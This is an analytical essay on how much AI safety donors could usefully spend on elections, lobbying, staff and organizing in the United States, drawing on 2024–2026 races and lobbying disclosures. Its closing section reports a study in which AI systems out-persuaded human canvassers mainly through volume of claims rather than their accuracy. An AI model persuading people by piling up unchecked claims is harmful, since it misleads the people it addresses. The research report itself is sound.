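The model is the crypto network Fairshake, which raised $260 million for the 2024 elections, three times as much as the pro-Israel group AIPAC, according to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. It backed likely winners in both parties and spent heavily against a few critics. It spent $10 million attacking its best-known target, Katie Porter, a California congresswoman who came third in the Senate primary. The advertisements used whatever would hurt her most and didn't mention cryptocurrency, which few voters cared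 about.

The House passed a bill backed by the crypto industry in May 2024, about two months after Porter's defeat. In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which gave the industry a legal framework for digital coins tied to the dollar. The Senate had passed it with 68 votes, 18 of them from Democrats. In a social media thread on AI lobbying, Eth wrote that almost no opponents of crypto were left in Congress, and that consultants called crypto the most important industry not to anger.

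Alexander argued that this kind of influence is surprisingly cheap. Americans spent about $5 billion on the 2018 elections and $12 billion on almonds that year. Fairshake's $260 million comes to less than $500,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress, a small sum for an industry worth hundreds of billions. AIPAC had already shown that the threat of spending could be enough. By Alexander's account, it was so well known for funding opponents of Israel's critics that most politicians avoided becoming a target.

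Readers who replied to Eth doubted that the money had done so much. One asked why other industries didn't spend $100 million if it bought this kind of power. Another suggested that Fairshake's staff were unusually good at politics, in which case giving the same sum to less skilled people would achieve much less. Trump's support for crypto may also have helped, since it gave Republicans a reason to vote for the bills whether or not they feared Fairshake.

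The two defeats that made Fairshake's reputation are also doubtful evidence that its spending decides elections. Porter finished about 16 points behind the second of the two candidates who advanced, a large gap to attribute to $10 million. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost by less than 4 points in 2024, when Trump carried the state by 11. But Fairshake could have gained influence from defeats it didn't cause if legislators believed its spending could unseat them. Brown's return to the Senate in 2026 may weaken that belief.

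Even if deterrence works, more money strengthens it only up to a point. Suppose a network has $30 million and an effective attack costs $10 million. If three legislators defy it, it can attack all of them, but if thirty do, each has only a 10 percent chance of being attacked. A larger reserve raises that risk, but once the network can afford to attack everyone likely to defy it, more money adds little. With ten plausible targets in an election cycle, it would reach that point at about $100 million.

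AI safety donors could instead use a reserve to promise legislators help if the industry attacks them, which is how Kovacevich described Public First's message to Rogelberg. Such a promise works like insurance, so the reserve has to cover only the likely attacks. If the industry can afford $50 million of attacks, a safety reserve of about that size would match them all, and a billion dollars would reassure legislators little more.

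### Did Leading the Future frighten anyone?

Leading the Future tried to repeat Fairshake's success with some of the same funders and staff. Its network had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Axios reported that it had $31 million ready in July, and Bot Mutiny reported $34 million in its autumn filings. Any politician could see that it had enough money for four more attacks the size of the one on Bores.

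Some politicians became more cautious. Leicht reported that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take positions on AI at all. Their silence suits an industry that wants no new rules, but it also makes it harder to get 60 senators to support the federal law Leading the Future wants. Leicht blamed the fight between the two networks, so Public First's money may also have contributed to the silence.

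Other politicians turned the money into a campaign issue. In his victory speech, Lasher told both sides of the AI industry that he wouldn't take his cues from them, and he promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. In Utah, the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticized AI super PACs in his state Senate campaign and won in June, according to Axios.

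The network's largest bet on a competitive general election race also failed. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, Stan reports. The same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

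Voters cared more about AI in 2026 than they had about crypto in 2024. Eth argued that donors can overrule public opinion only when few people change their votes over the issue. Crypto met that condition in 2024, but AI only partly met it by 2026. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other. Data centers gave some voters a local reason to care, and Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to them helped shape key races. A politician who defied the AI industry could therefore gain votes as well as lose them.

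None of this proves that deterrence failed, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill usually leaves no record, while those who fight back make news. Bores warned that the attacks would discourage other lawmakers, and he did lose. But the seat went to Lasher, a legislator who had backed the same law, which made the result a less clear warning to others. Leading the Future didn't publicly celebrate Bores's defeat.

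### Reading the win-loss records

Both networks could claim successes in 2026, but the clearest cases show how little a simple count reveals.

| Race | Network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Bores | Bores lost to another supporter of AI regulation |
| New York House primary | Public First, $13.2 million for Bores | Bores lost |
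| Texas House primary | Leading the Future, about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober | Gober won |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado House seat | Public First, $600,000 against the Republican incumbent | The incumbent lost |

The Texas race is the closest to Fairshake's method. The Texas Tribune reported that the advertisement called Gober a "Trump conservative" and didn't explicitly mention AI. It was cheap, and nobody spent millions in response, which fits the idea that small sums go further in quiet primaries. But a single victory doesn't show whether Gober needed the help.

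Counting every race makes the industry look much stronger, because networks tend to back candidates who would win anyway. For instance, Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC supported two New York incumbents in relatively uncompetitive primaries. White found that crypto and AI super PACs never lost a race in which their candidate was the clear favorite.

According to White, the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races that news organizations had called by the morning after the election. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, and most of that was crypto money. If each race had been an independent coin toss, the side they backed would have won three or fewer about 7 percent of the time. But the races weren't independent, since a strong Democratic year hurt Republicans everywhere. The nine losses are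 therefore weak evidence that the money did harm, and no evidence that it did much good.

The same problem affects Public First. It called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Stan reports that most of the Republicans that either network backed lost. Public First's success in Colorado was against a Republican, in a year when many Republicans lost. Leading the Future's candidates may also have lost for reasons other than Public First's spending.

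Public First showed that AI safety donors can raise money quickly and match an industry network in a race they care about. But it failed to elect the candidate it most wanted, even though it spent more than half of its primary money on him. His loss doesn't show that voters rejected his views on AI, since Lasher held similar ones, or that smaller or earlier gifts would have failed. According to Leicht, campaign operatives argue that the spending was worthwhile because it stopped Leading the Future from gaining Fairshake's reputation for ending careers.

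That is a reasonable defense, but we can't judge it by counting wins. If state legislators who know what happened to Bores still introduce strong AI bills in 2027, that would be better evidence that Public First's protection is valuable than any seat it helped win in November.

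## Lobbying and the limited attention of Congress

Donors can still try to influence members of Congress after an election, whoever wins. Most lobbying money pays salaries. A lobbyist meets the staff who advise a member, explains what a bill would do, suggests wording and finds out which other offices might support it. Staff often welcome the help because they are short of time. A House member can employ at most 18 permanent staff, and the one who handles technology usually handles several other subjects too.

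Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help members of Congress who already agree with them. They saw lobbying as more like lending an ally extra staff than persuading an opponent. The Center for AI Policy, a safety group that closed in 2025 when its money ran out, did some of this work. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff, and in three cases a congressional office accepted its changes to a draft bill, including a change that gave a safety office more power.

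Money also helps people get meetings. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that Bruce Mehlman, whose lobbying firm is one of the busiest on AI, joined President Trump and technology executives at a White House meeting in December 2025. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) describes an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose which offices would learn that these people were donors and which would hear only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors. The experiment measured only who came to the meetings, so it doesn't show whether donations affected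 what the offices later did. It also provides no evidence that a very large donor gets more than an ordinary one.

### What companies and safety groups report

Federal law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports on their work (GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, 2026). These reports show that AI companies' lobbying has grown fast from a low base. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000 (Axios, 2025). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026). In the third quarter, the two companies and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier (POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

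Safety groups report spending far less. The AI Policy Network, which lobbies on the risks of superintelligence, spent $349,000 in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Legis1. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 in all of 2025. A filing published by the U.S. Senate (2025), apparently from Encode, lists $50,000 for one quarter. The table compares these amounts with the latest company figures. Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The other companies' figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times.

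| Organization | Period | Federal lobbying | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | $5.9 million | $5.9 million |
| Google | First half of 2026 | $6.5 million | $3.3 million |
| Microsoft | First half of 2026 | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $3.53 million | $1.8 million |
| OpenAI | First half of 2026 | $2.22 million | $1.1 million |
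| AI Policy Network | First three quarters of 2025 | $349,000 | $116,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2025 | $310,000 | $78,000 |
| Encode | Second quarter of 2025 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

At these rates, the three safety groups together spend about $1 million a year, and Anthropic and OpenAI spend nearly 12 times as much. The total for safety groups is higher because others, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, also lobby, and some have probably grown since 2025. The disclosures also leave out research and most public education, which take up much of these groups' budgets.

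### How much of the companies' lobbying concerns AI safety

The company totals cover every subject a company lobbies on. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that the largest technology firms also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy. Most of Meta's $5.9 million may therefore have little to do with AI. Anthropic's total needs almost no correction, because its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists seven in-house lobbyists, and nearly every issue they worked on concerned AI or the export of AI chips.

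A better starting point for the whole industry is the nearly $130 million that lobbyists earned from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). That is about 2.5 percent of the $5.3 billion that Bloomberg Government counts for all federal lobbying that year. But the AI figure includes work for hospitals, retailers, weapons makers and many others with no particular interest in safety rules for advanced AI.

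*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Many had several clients, so there were 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs. Software and media companies, including Google and Meta, accounted for 1,882 of these pairs, or 31 percent. If they also paid 31 percent of the $130 million, they spent about $40 million. Much of that went to lobbying on government contracts, copyright and data centers. If a quarter of the $40 million went to lobbying on safety rules or on overriding state AI laws, which is only a guess, that was about $10 million.

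So the companies spent perhaps $10 million to $40 million in 2025 on lobbying relevant to AI safety law, or 10 to 40 times what the three safety groups spent. This estimate could be too low, because the $130 million appears to come from lobbying firms' earnings and may leave out what companies spent on their own staff. But some of the money supported safety groups' aims. Anthropic's lobbyists, for example, worked on AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

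### How much time staff have for AI

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, estimated in 2025 that the average congressional staffer could spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. If one staffer in each of the 535 members' offices had 25 minutes, Congress would have 223 hours a year for the subject, enough to occupy a single lobbyist for about six weeks.

The estimate is probably much too low now for the staff who cover technology. Members have introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, according to an American Action Forum count that POGO cites, and somebody in each sponsor's office had to work on them. The number of lobbyists is another reason to think the estimate is too low. If each of the 6,110 pairings led to ten half-hour meetings a year, spread evenly across Congress, every member's office would spend 57 hours a year on them, or more than five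 hours with a tenth as many meetings.

But more attention to AI doesn't necessarily mean more attention to catastrophic risk, because much of the new lobbying is about other things. Tanglis and O'Grady found that the number of lobbyists working on data centers rose from 68 in 2022 to about 400 in 2025. A staffer who spends a morning on electricity prices may count it as time spent on AI.

Some funders worry that a new safety group would take meetings away from existing ones. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy doubted this, since one group's work can make an office more interested in hearing from others. Senator Richard Blumenthal, for example, spoke at the center's demonstration of AI risks and later attended other safety events. Such an effect is plausible in an office that has barely thought about the subject, but much less so when the group is the fifth to visit that month.

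### Few bills move, and few people shape them

Only 1 or 2 percent of the bills introduced in recent Congresses have become law on their own. At that rate, one or two of the 99 AI bills would pass. Many provisions become law as part of a larger bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense authorization, and a few committee and leadership staff negotiate the final text.

In October 2025, the Senate passed its defense bill with a provision called the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China and certain other countries. Nvidia lobbied against it, and House and Senate negotiators dropped it. During those negotiations, a safety group needed to reach a few dozen people within a few weeks, and those people had to trust it enough to listen. Another hundred meetings with ordinary members' offices would have helped little.

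Much of that trust comes from having worked together. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees. The lobbyists' knowledge and skill could hardly have changed that quickly, so clients had been paying partly for the connection.

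Safety groups have already hired some well-connected lobbyists. One who works for Americans for Responsible Innovation was once Senator Amy Klobuchar's chief of staff, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION*. A second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026), apparently from the AI Policy Network, lists seven lobbyists, including two former congressmen and former aides to leading Democrats. They worked on about 20 bills, so a group with a small budget can already follow much of what Congress is doing on AI.

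A group can also hire lobbyists for their connections. Kyle House Group, a lobbying firm that has worked for the large AI safety funder Coefficient Giving, had 12 clients and earned $570,000 in one quarter, according to Legis1. That averages about $190,000 per client per year, which any serious donor can afford. But few people are close to any one committee chair, and other clients want to hire them too. A lobbyist's connections can also lose value suddenly. Because Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, every Republican chair will lose the post in January 2027, and lobbyists who know the new chairs will be in demand.

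### Does the side with more money win?

The largest study of this question is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), in which Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues for up to four years. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and recorded who was on each side, what resources they had and what happened. On about 60 percent of the issues, policy didn't change at all. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more to campaigns did so 50 percent of the time. The side with more former officials among its lobbyists won more often, 63 percent of the time, and the side with more senior allies in government won 78 percent of the time.

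Baumgartner and colleagues gave two main reasons for the weak effect of money. On most issues, one coalition opposes another, and each usually includes both rich and poor groups. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, so a rich industry may already have most of what it wants and spend its money defending it.

These results don't prove that money is useless. The study covered issues on which people were already lobbying, so it missed any that a powerful industry had kept off the agenda, and it offers little evidence about causes with almost no lobbyists. The first reason also applies poorly to AI safety groups, which have few rich allies on most bills. Still, once both sides have lobbyists, the richer side seems to have little advantage. Because policy usually stays the same, safety groups should find it easier to protect state AI laws than to pass a federal one.

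Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Kang collected all federal energy legislation from the 2007–2008 Congress, along with the energy industry's lobbying on it, and estimated how much the spending changed each policy's chance of becoming law. The effect was real but very small, but the companies' average return was over 130 percent because the laws were worth so much to them. For example, if a law is worth $1 billion to a company, raising the law's chance of passing by 0.23 percentage points is worth an expected $2.3 million, a 130 percent return on $1 million of lobbying.

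The same arithmetic could favor AI safety donors, who think a good law would be worth far more than $1 billion. But the 130 percent figure is an average, and it doesn't show how much a safety group could usefully spend, because in Kang's model each company stops lobbying when the next dollar would only just pay for itself.

### The cost of covering every office

One way to estimate that amount is to work out what it would cost for safety groups to meet regularly with every office that matters. The table assumes half-hour meetings. The numbers of meetings and the sizes of the groups of members are guesses, except for the total of 535 members of Congress.

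| Offices | Number | Meetings with each per year | Total meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee and leadership staffs | 40 | 24 | 960 |
| Members on the main AI committees and likely swing votes | 120 | 8 | 960 |
| All other members | 415 | 3 | 1,245 |
| White House and agency offices | 15 | 24 | 360 |
| Total | 590 | | 3,525 |

If a full-time lobbyist holds five meetings in each of the roughly 30 weeks when Congress is in session, and spends the rest of the time preparing and following up, that comes to about 150 meetings a year. At that rate, 24 lobbyists could hold all the meetings, up to 3,600 a year. With one policy analyst per lobbyist to draft bills and answer questions, and one manager or communications person for every two lobbyists, the staff would total 60. At $300,000 each for pay, benefits and office costs, they would cost $18 million a year. Ten outside firms at $190,000 each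 would bring the total to about $20 million.

The least certain input is the number of meetings a lobbyist can hold. The Center for AI Policy's whole team averaged about 200 meetings a year, so 150 for one person may be too many, though the team also ran briefings and wrote reports and model bills.

| Meetings per lobbyist per year | Lobbyists | Total staff | Annual cost, with outside firms |
|---|---|---|---|
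| 300 | 12 | 30 | $11 million |
| 150 | 24 | 60 | $20 million |
| 75 | 47 | 118 | $37 million |

If Green-Lowe's estimate still held, ordinary members' offices and offices on the AI committees would each have time for only one half-hour meeting a year. Covering everyone would take 13 lobbyists and about $12 million. The cost would be lower because safety groups can usefully spend less on lobbying staff who have less time.

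Donors have reasons to spend more than $20 million. A conservative office may trust only a conservative group, and Leicht's proposal for many organizations with different politics would mean some duplication. Two complete teams would cost about $40 million. Donors can also create more staff time by paying for fellowships that place technical experts in congressional offices, although the number of offices and suitable experts is limited. Beyond that, extra money would mostly go to higher salaries and repeat visits to people who have already heard the case. All of this assumes the groups can find dozens of good lobbyists, which may be harder than finding the money to pay them.

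### Matching an opponent's budget and being heard

Many advocates think a limit of $20 million or $40 million must be too low because companies spend so much more than safety groups. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." According to Issue One (2026), six large technology and AI companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, more than 13 times the 24 in the middle estimate above.

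The comparison shows that safety groups are far from saturation today. If they spend $1 million or $2 million a year on lobbying, they could increase that at least tenfold before reaching $20 million. But they don't necessarily need to match the companies' budgets. Many of those 324 people also lobby for other clients or on other subjects, and each company pays separately to pursue its own contracts, taxes and lawsuits. A staffer who hears from ten companies that a bill would be unworkable needs a good answer from somebody credible, and hearing it from ten safety groups would add little.

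Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could speak to President Trump directly, which probably mattered more than the number of lobbyists the company hired, so Nvidia's record supports matching less than it seems to. The company spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about seven times as much as the year before, and the government then let it sell more advanced chips to China. But in the middle of that year, Axios noted that Nvidia was winning in Washington while spending less than other technology giants.

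The case for matching is strongest if influence depends on a group's share of all lobbying, which the contest formula from the New York race can represent. Suppose the companies spend $40 million a year lobbying on safety law, the high end of the estimate above, and don't respond when safety groups spend more.

| Safety groups' annual spending | Their share of the total | Gain in share from another $1 million, at that rate |
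|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2% | 2.4 points |
| $20 million | 33% | 1.1 points |
| $40 million | 50% | 0.6 points |
| $100 million | 71% | 0.2 points |

Even on this assumption, once spending reaches $100 million a year, another dollar does less than a tenth as much as it does today. The companies would probably respond by spending more, since $40 million a year is trivial for firms of their size, and that would reduce the return further. A donor who believes in matching could reasonably spend more than the cost of full coverage, perhaps $50 million or $100 million a year, but would still struggle to justify hundreds of millions.

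## People and organizations as the limit

About 60 people could cover every important office in Congress. The AI safety donors who will soon be rich could easily pay them, but finding them is harder. Somebody has to choose which groups get the money, and those groups need people who know what a committee chair will accept, who can write a bill, and who can fill a town hall.

The numbers in the table are rough. Only the count of grantmakers comes from a published estimate, and it is worldwide. The other counts and the costs are guesses for the United States. The costs include benefits and office space.

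| Role | People in AI safety now | Yearly cost of each | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantmakers and donor advisers | 30–60 | $300,000 | Months for a junior, years to develop a senior |
| Senior political operatives | 10–30 | $500,000 | Ten years to train, months to recruit from elsewhere |
| Lobbyists and policy staff | 50–100 | $300,000 | About a year to build a team of ten |
| Paid organizers | Under 50 | $100,000 | Weeks to hire, a year or more to build local groups |

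The guess for the number of lobbyists and policy staff is based on an estimate that advocacy gets about 2.5 percent of the roughly $800 million a year that donors spend on AI safety. That is $20 million, enough for 67 people at $300,000 each. The true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent, so the number of people could be anywhere from 27 to 400.

### The people who choose the grants

The count of 30 to 60 grantmakers comes from a former employee of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, who spent about 20 minutes on it in March 2026. Including managers and advisers raises it to between 70 and 90. If the 30 to 60 grantmakers direct $1 billion this year, as the former employee expected, each will handle an average of $17 million to $33 million.

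In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He was recruiting at the time. Coefficient had extended its deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hired fewer people than planned.

At those rates, another $1 billion a year would take 10 to 33 more grantmakers, whose salaries would cost at most 1 percent of the money. Coefficient's staff for global catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26 to 36 percent a year. If the whole field grew that fast from 45 grantmakers, it would add 12 to 16 in a year, enough to direct another $360 million to $1.6 billion a year. A shortage of grantmakers would therefore slow the new money, but it wouldn't limit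 political giving to tens of millions of dollars.

Some readers doubted that the shortage was real. One, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, named five organizations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but said that an organization that could use more money well might still fall below Coefficient's funding bar, or might be waiting for someone to investigate it. Only the second case reflects a shortage of grantmakers. An organization below the bar is saturated, and hiring more grantmakers wouldn't change that.

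Most of these grantmakers also know more about research than about politics. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy found that major AI safety funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. Grantmakers can renew support for a proven group quickly, but finding a founder for a new group takes far more staff time per dollar.

### The organizations and how fast they can grow

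A political donor can avoid most of that work by writing one large check to an established group. There are few to choose from.

| Organization | Main political work | Latest indication of size |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Elections and issue advertising | Its network had raised over $80 million by mid-2026 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Lobbying and issue advertising | Raised $5.2 million in 2024 |
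| AI Policy Network | Lobbying on superintelligence | Seven lobbyists in 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying, especially on chips | $310,000 of lobbying in 2025 |
| Encode | State and federal lobbying | $50,000 of federal lobbying in one quarter of 2025 |
| Secure AI Project | State safety bills | Worked on the main California and New York laws |
| ControlAI | Briefing lawmakers on extinction risk | Over 250 lawmakers in four countries |
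| PauseAI US | Volunteers and lobbying | More than 15 local groups in 2025 |
| Humans First Action | Conservative organizing | Town halls in ten cities in 2026 |

Public budget figures run a year or two behind because nonprofits file their tax returns late. ARI's revenue rose about tenfold, from $502,000 in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024, according to LucidoData's *AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LTD*. It spent about half of that, $2.6 million, in what appears to be the same year, according to Siviq. But ARI started in 2023, and a group's first months are a poor guide to how fast it can grow later.

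Suppose a group spends $10 million in 2027 and grows by 50 percent a year. Its annual budget reaches $100 million after

ln(100 ÷ 10) ÷ ln(1.5) = 5.7 years

so 2033 is the first full year in which it spends that much. Its total spending since 2027 passes $100 million sooner, in 2031. The last column below assumes that staff numbers grow with the budget and that nobody leaves.

| Growth per year | Budget in 2028 | Budget in 2030 | First year above $100 million | Staff with less than a year in the job |
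|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $12.5 million | $20 million | 2038 | 20% |
| 50% | $15 million | $34 million | 2033 | 33% |
| 100% | $20 million | $80 million | 2031 | 50% |
| 200% | $30 million | $270 million | 2030 | 67% |

When a group doubles every year, half its staff are always new, and experienced staff spend much of their time interviewing and training. The Center for AI Policy had trouble hiring even at a small scale. It took all of 2024 to hire a team of ten, because its director recruited one or two people at a time on an uncertain budget. People familiar with its funding still thought its worst mistake was hiring too quickly. Some employees didn't suit their roles, the team lacked technical expertise, and two early members left after disagreements about direction.

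Faster growth is possible. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, grew out of a program that received $250,000 from Coefficient in 2019. Coefficient gave MATS nearly $40 million in 2025, so its funding grew about 130 percent a year, though the 2025 money may cover several years. But MATS can run the same course for each new class, while a lobbying group has to respond to what Congress does.

These limits apply to spending on staff and hardly at all to advertising. Public First's network went from nothing to more than $80 million in under a year, because a few people can place large orders with advertising firms. A donor who insists on spending $100 million in 2027 can do so, but nearly all of it will go to advertising, and a handful of people will decide what the advertisements say.

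### Leicht's case for many groups

Leicht thought in July 2026 that this handful was too small and its members too similar. He argued that a group needs experienced staff, a reputation and tested messages, and that a fund that merely pools donations has none of these. He wanted established philanthropies to start finding founders and paying for polls immediately, and he wanted future donors to announce, before they could sell their shares, what they would support.

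He wanted variety because politicians care who is asking. A Republican outsider might listen to a donor who worries about AI, but not if that donor has roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist would avoid anyone close to the AI companies. The donors also disagree. Some want to nationalize the companies, while others think the safest course is for the companies to keep releasing models in public. Variety would also leave opponents without a single target.

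Leicht's main example was the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4 (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026)). It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, by Leicht's account, it would have made the strongest state safety rules federal law, with better enforcement, and given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money and authority.

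Safety groups had begun to campaign before they saw the text. On May 21, a coalition told Trahan to reject any deal that overrode state AI laws, in a letter that Tech Oversight (2026) published. ARI began advertising in Massachusetts against overriding state laws the week the draft was released. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that the bill would turn state laws from a minimum into a maximum, according to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. Leicht complained that the advertisements ignored the bill's safety rules and focused on school shootings and civil rights. ArcaMax reports that Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but opposed overriding state laws and thought the bill fell short of what safety requires.

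Leicht liked the draft but doubted it would have passed anyway. He worried that the next legislator who cares about safety and is willing to trade something for it will now expect attack ads.

The groups Leicht criticized have good reason to work as one bloc. Demand Progress gathered more than 130 organizations against the bill, including a large union. ARI helped organize a letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states, according to Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). A dozen small groups with different aims could hardly have done that. In Leicht's summary of the argument, Democrats will probably write the rules for technology, and no Democrat can win a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion. Most members of that alliance would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on advanced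 AI.

The bloc also expected better offers if it waited, and some evidence suggests it was right. Opposition to the larger package evidently did not kill its safety provisions. Seven weeks after the draft came out, House members introduced a separate bipartisan bill based on part of it, with audits and transparency reports for the leading developers (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

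Leicht's plan also has a practical problem, because founding new groups takes more grantmaker time per dollar than anything else and spreads a small number of senior operatives more thinly. But he is right that an alliance built around unions and consumer groups will struggle to win the five or six Republican senators that a federal safety law would need. Three or four well-staffed groups with really different politics, at least one of them trusted by conservatives, would probably bring most of the benefit he wants.

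### Evidence that money was the real shortage

Until 2026, people who worked in AI safety advocacy complained more about a lack of money than a lack of people. The closure of the Center for AI Policy is weak evidence of a general funding shortage, since several people who knew the funders blamed the center's own failings. The 2.5 percent share of funding that goes to advocacy is better evidence, as is the lack of training. The former employee counted more than ten programs that prepared people for AI safety research in 2025 and none that prepared them for advocacy.

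Some experienced people couldn't find jobs in AI safety. A British lobbyist with five or six years of experience and good government contacts wanted to move into the field, but had seen only one or two openings in six to twelve months of looking. One person's search in London is weak evidence about Washington, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that groups were desperate for staff.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, argued that groups could hire operatives from other causes if donors paid properly. Recruiters charge about 20 percent of a new employee's salary to find candidates. Experienced advocates often have families and mortgages, and they won't leave a secure job for a group with six months of funding, so he wanted donors to commit money for several years. If he is right, unreliable funding causes part of the apparent talent shortage.

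The backgrounds of the field's leaders support his view, since many of them came from elsewhere. Carson is a former congressman, Steinhauser worked on campaigns for years, and the AI Policy Network's head of lobbying came from the Defense Department. Leicht also thought that donors could recruit senior operatives, but warned that such people won't take tactical orders from funders. A donor who wants experienced staff has to accept their judgment about when to compromise.

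The next few months are an unusually good time to hire. Republicans lost roughly 40 House seats in November, and each of those offices had up to 18 permanent staff, so as many as 700 people with Republican contacts will be looking for work in January 2027. The most senior cannot lobby their former offices for a year, but they can advise, write policy and talk to reporters. If a group waits for donors to sell their shares in the spring, many of these staff will already have taken other jobs.

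### Canvassers, volunteers and members

Canvassing can absorb money quickly because firms already hire canvassers in bulk. At $30 an hour each, a thousand canvassers working 30 hours a week for ten weeks would cost $9 million. If each had four conversations an hour, they would talk to 1.2 million voters at $7.50 each. If they persuaded 1 voter in 800, which is Kalla and Broockman's best estimate for general elections, they would win over 1,500 people at $6,000 each. Canvassers may do better in primaries or on issues, where long conversations have sometimes changed opinions for months, but those conversations also cost more.

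Legislators care more about volunteers than about paid advocates, because volunteers may vote on the issue and bring their friends. Money helps only indirectly. PauseAI US would need about 29 times as many local groups to have one in each of the 435 House districts, which would take nearly five years even if the number doubled every year. If one paid organizer can support ten groups, 44 organizers could support them all for a modest $4.4 million a year.

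Research on membership groups suggests why this takes so long. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared more and less active local chapters of two national associations. The less active chapters mostly asked people to do easy things, such as signing a petition. The most active ones did this too, but also built relationships among members and gave them responsibility, so that members became leaders who could recruit others. By that standard, the 3,800 signatures that safety groups collected in Massachusetts, reported in MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan*, are a list of people to start with rather than an organization.

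### Whether AI can do the work instead

AI can already do some of a canvasser's job better than a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people argued for British policies, using about 16,000 written conversations. The AI shifted opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had prepared for hours. In another test, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and canvassers by 7 pence.

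The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, which should worry any group that depends on its reputation for honesty.

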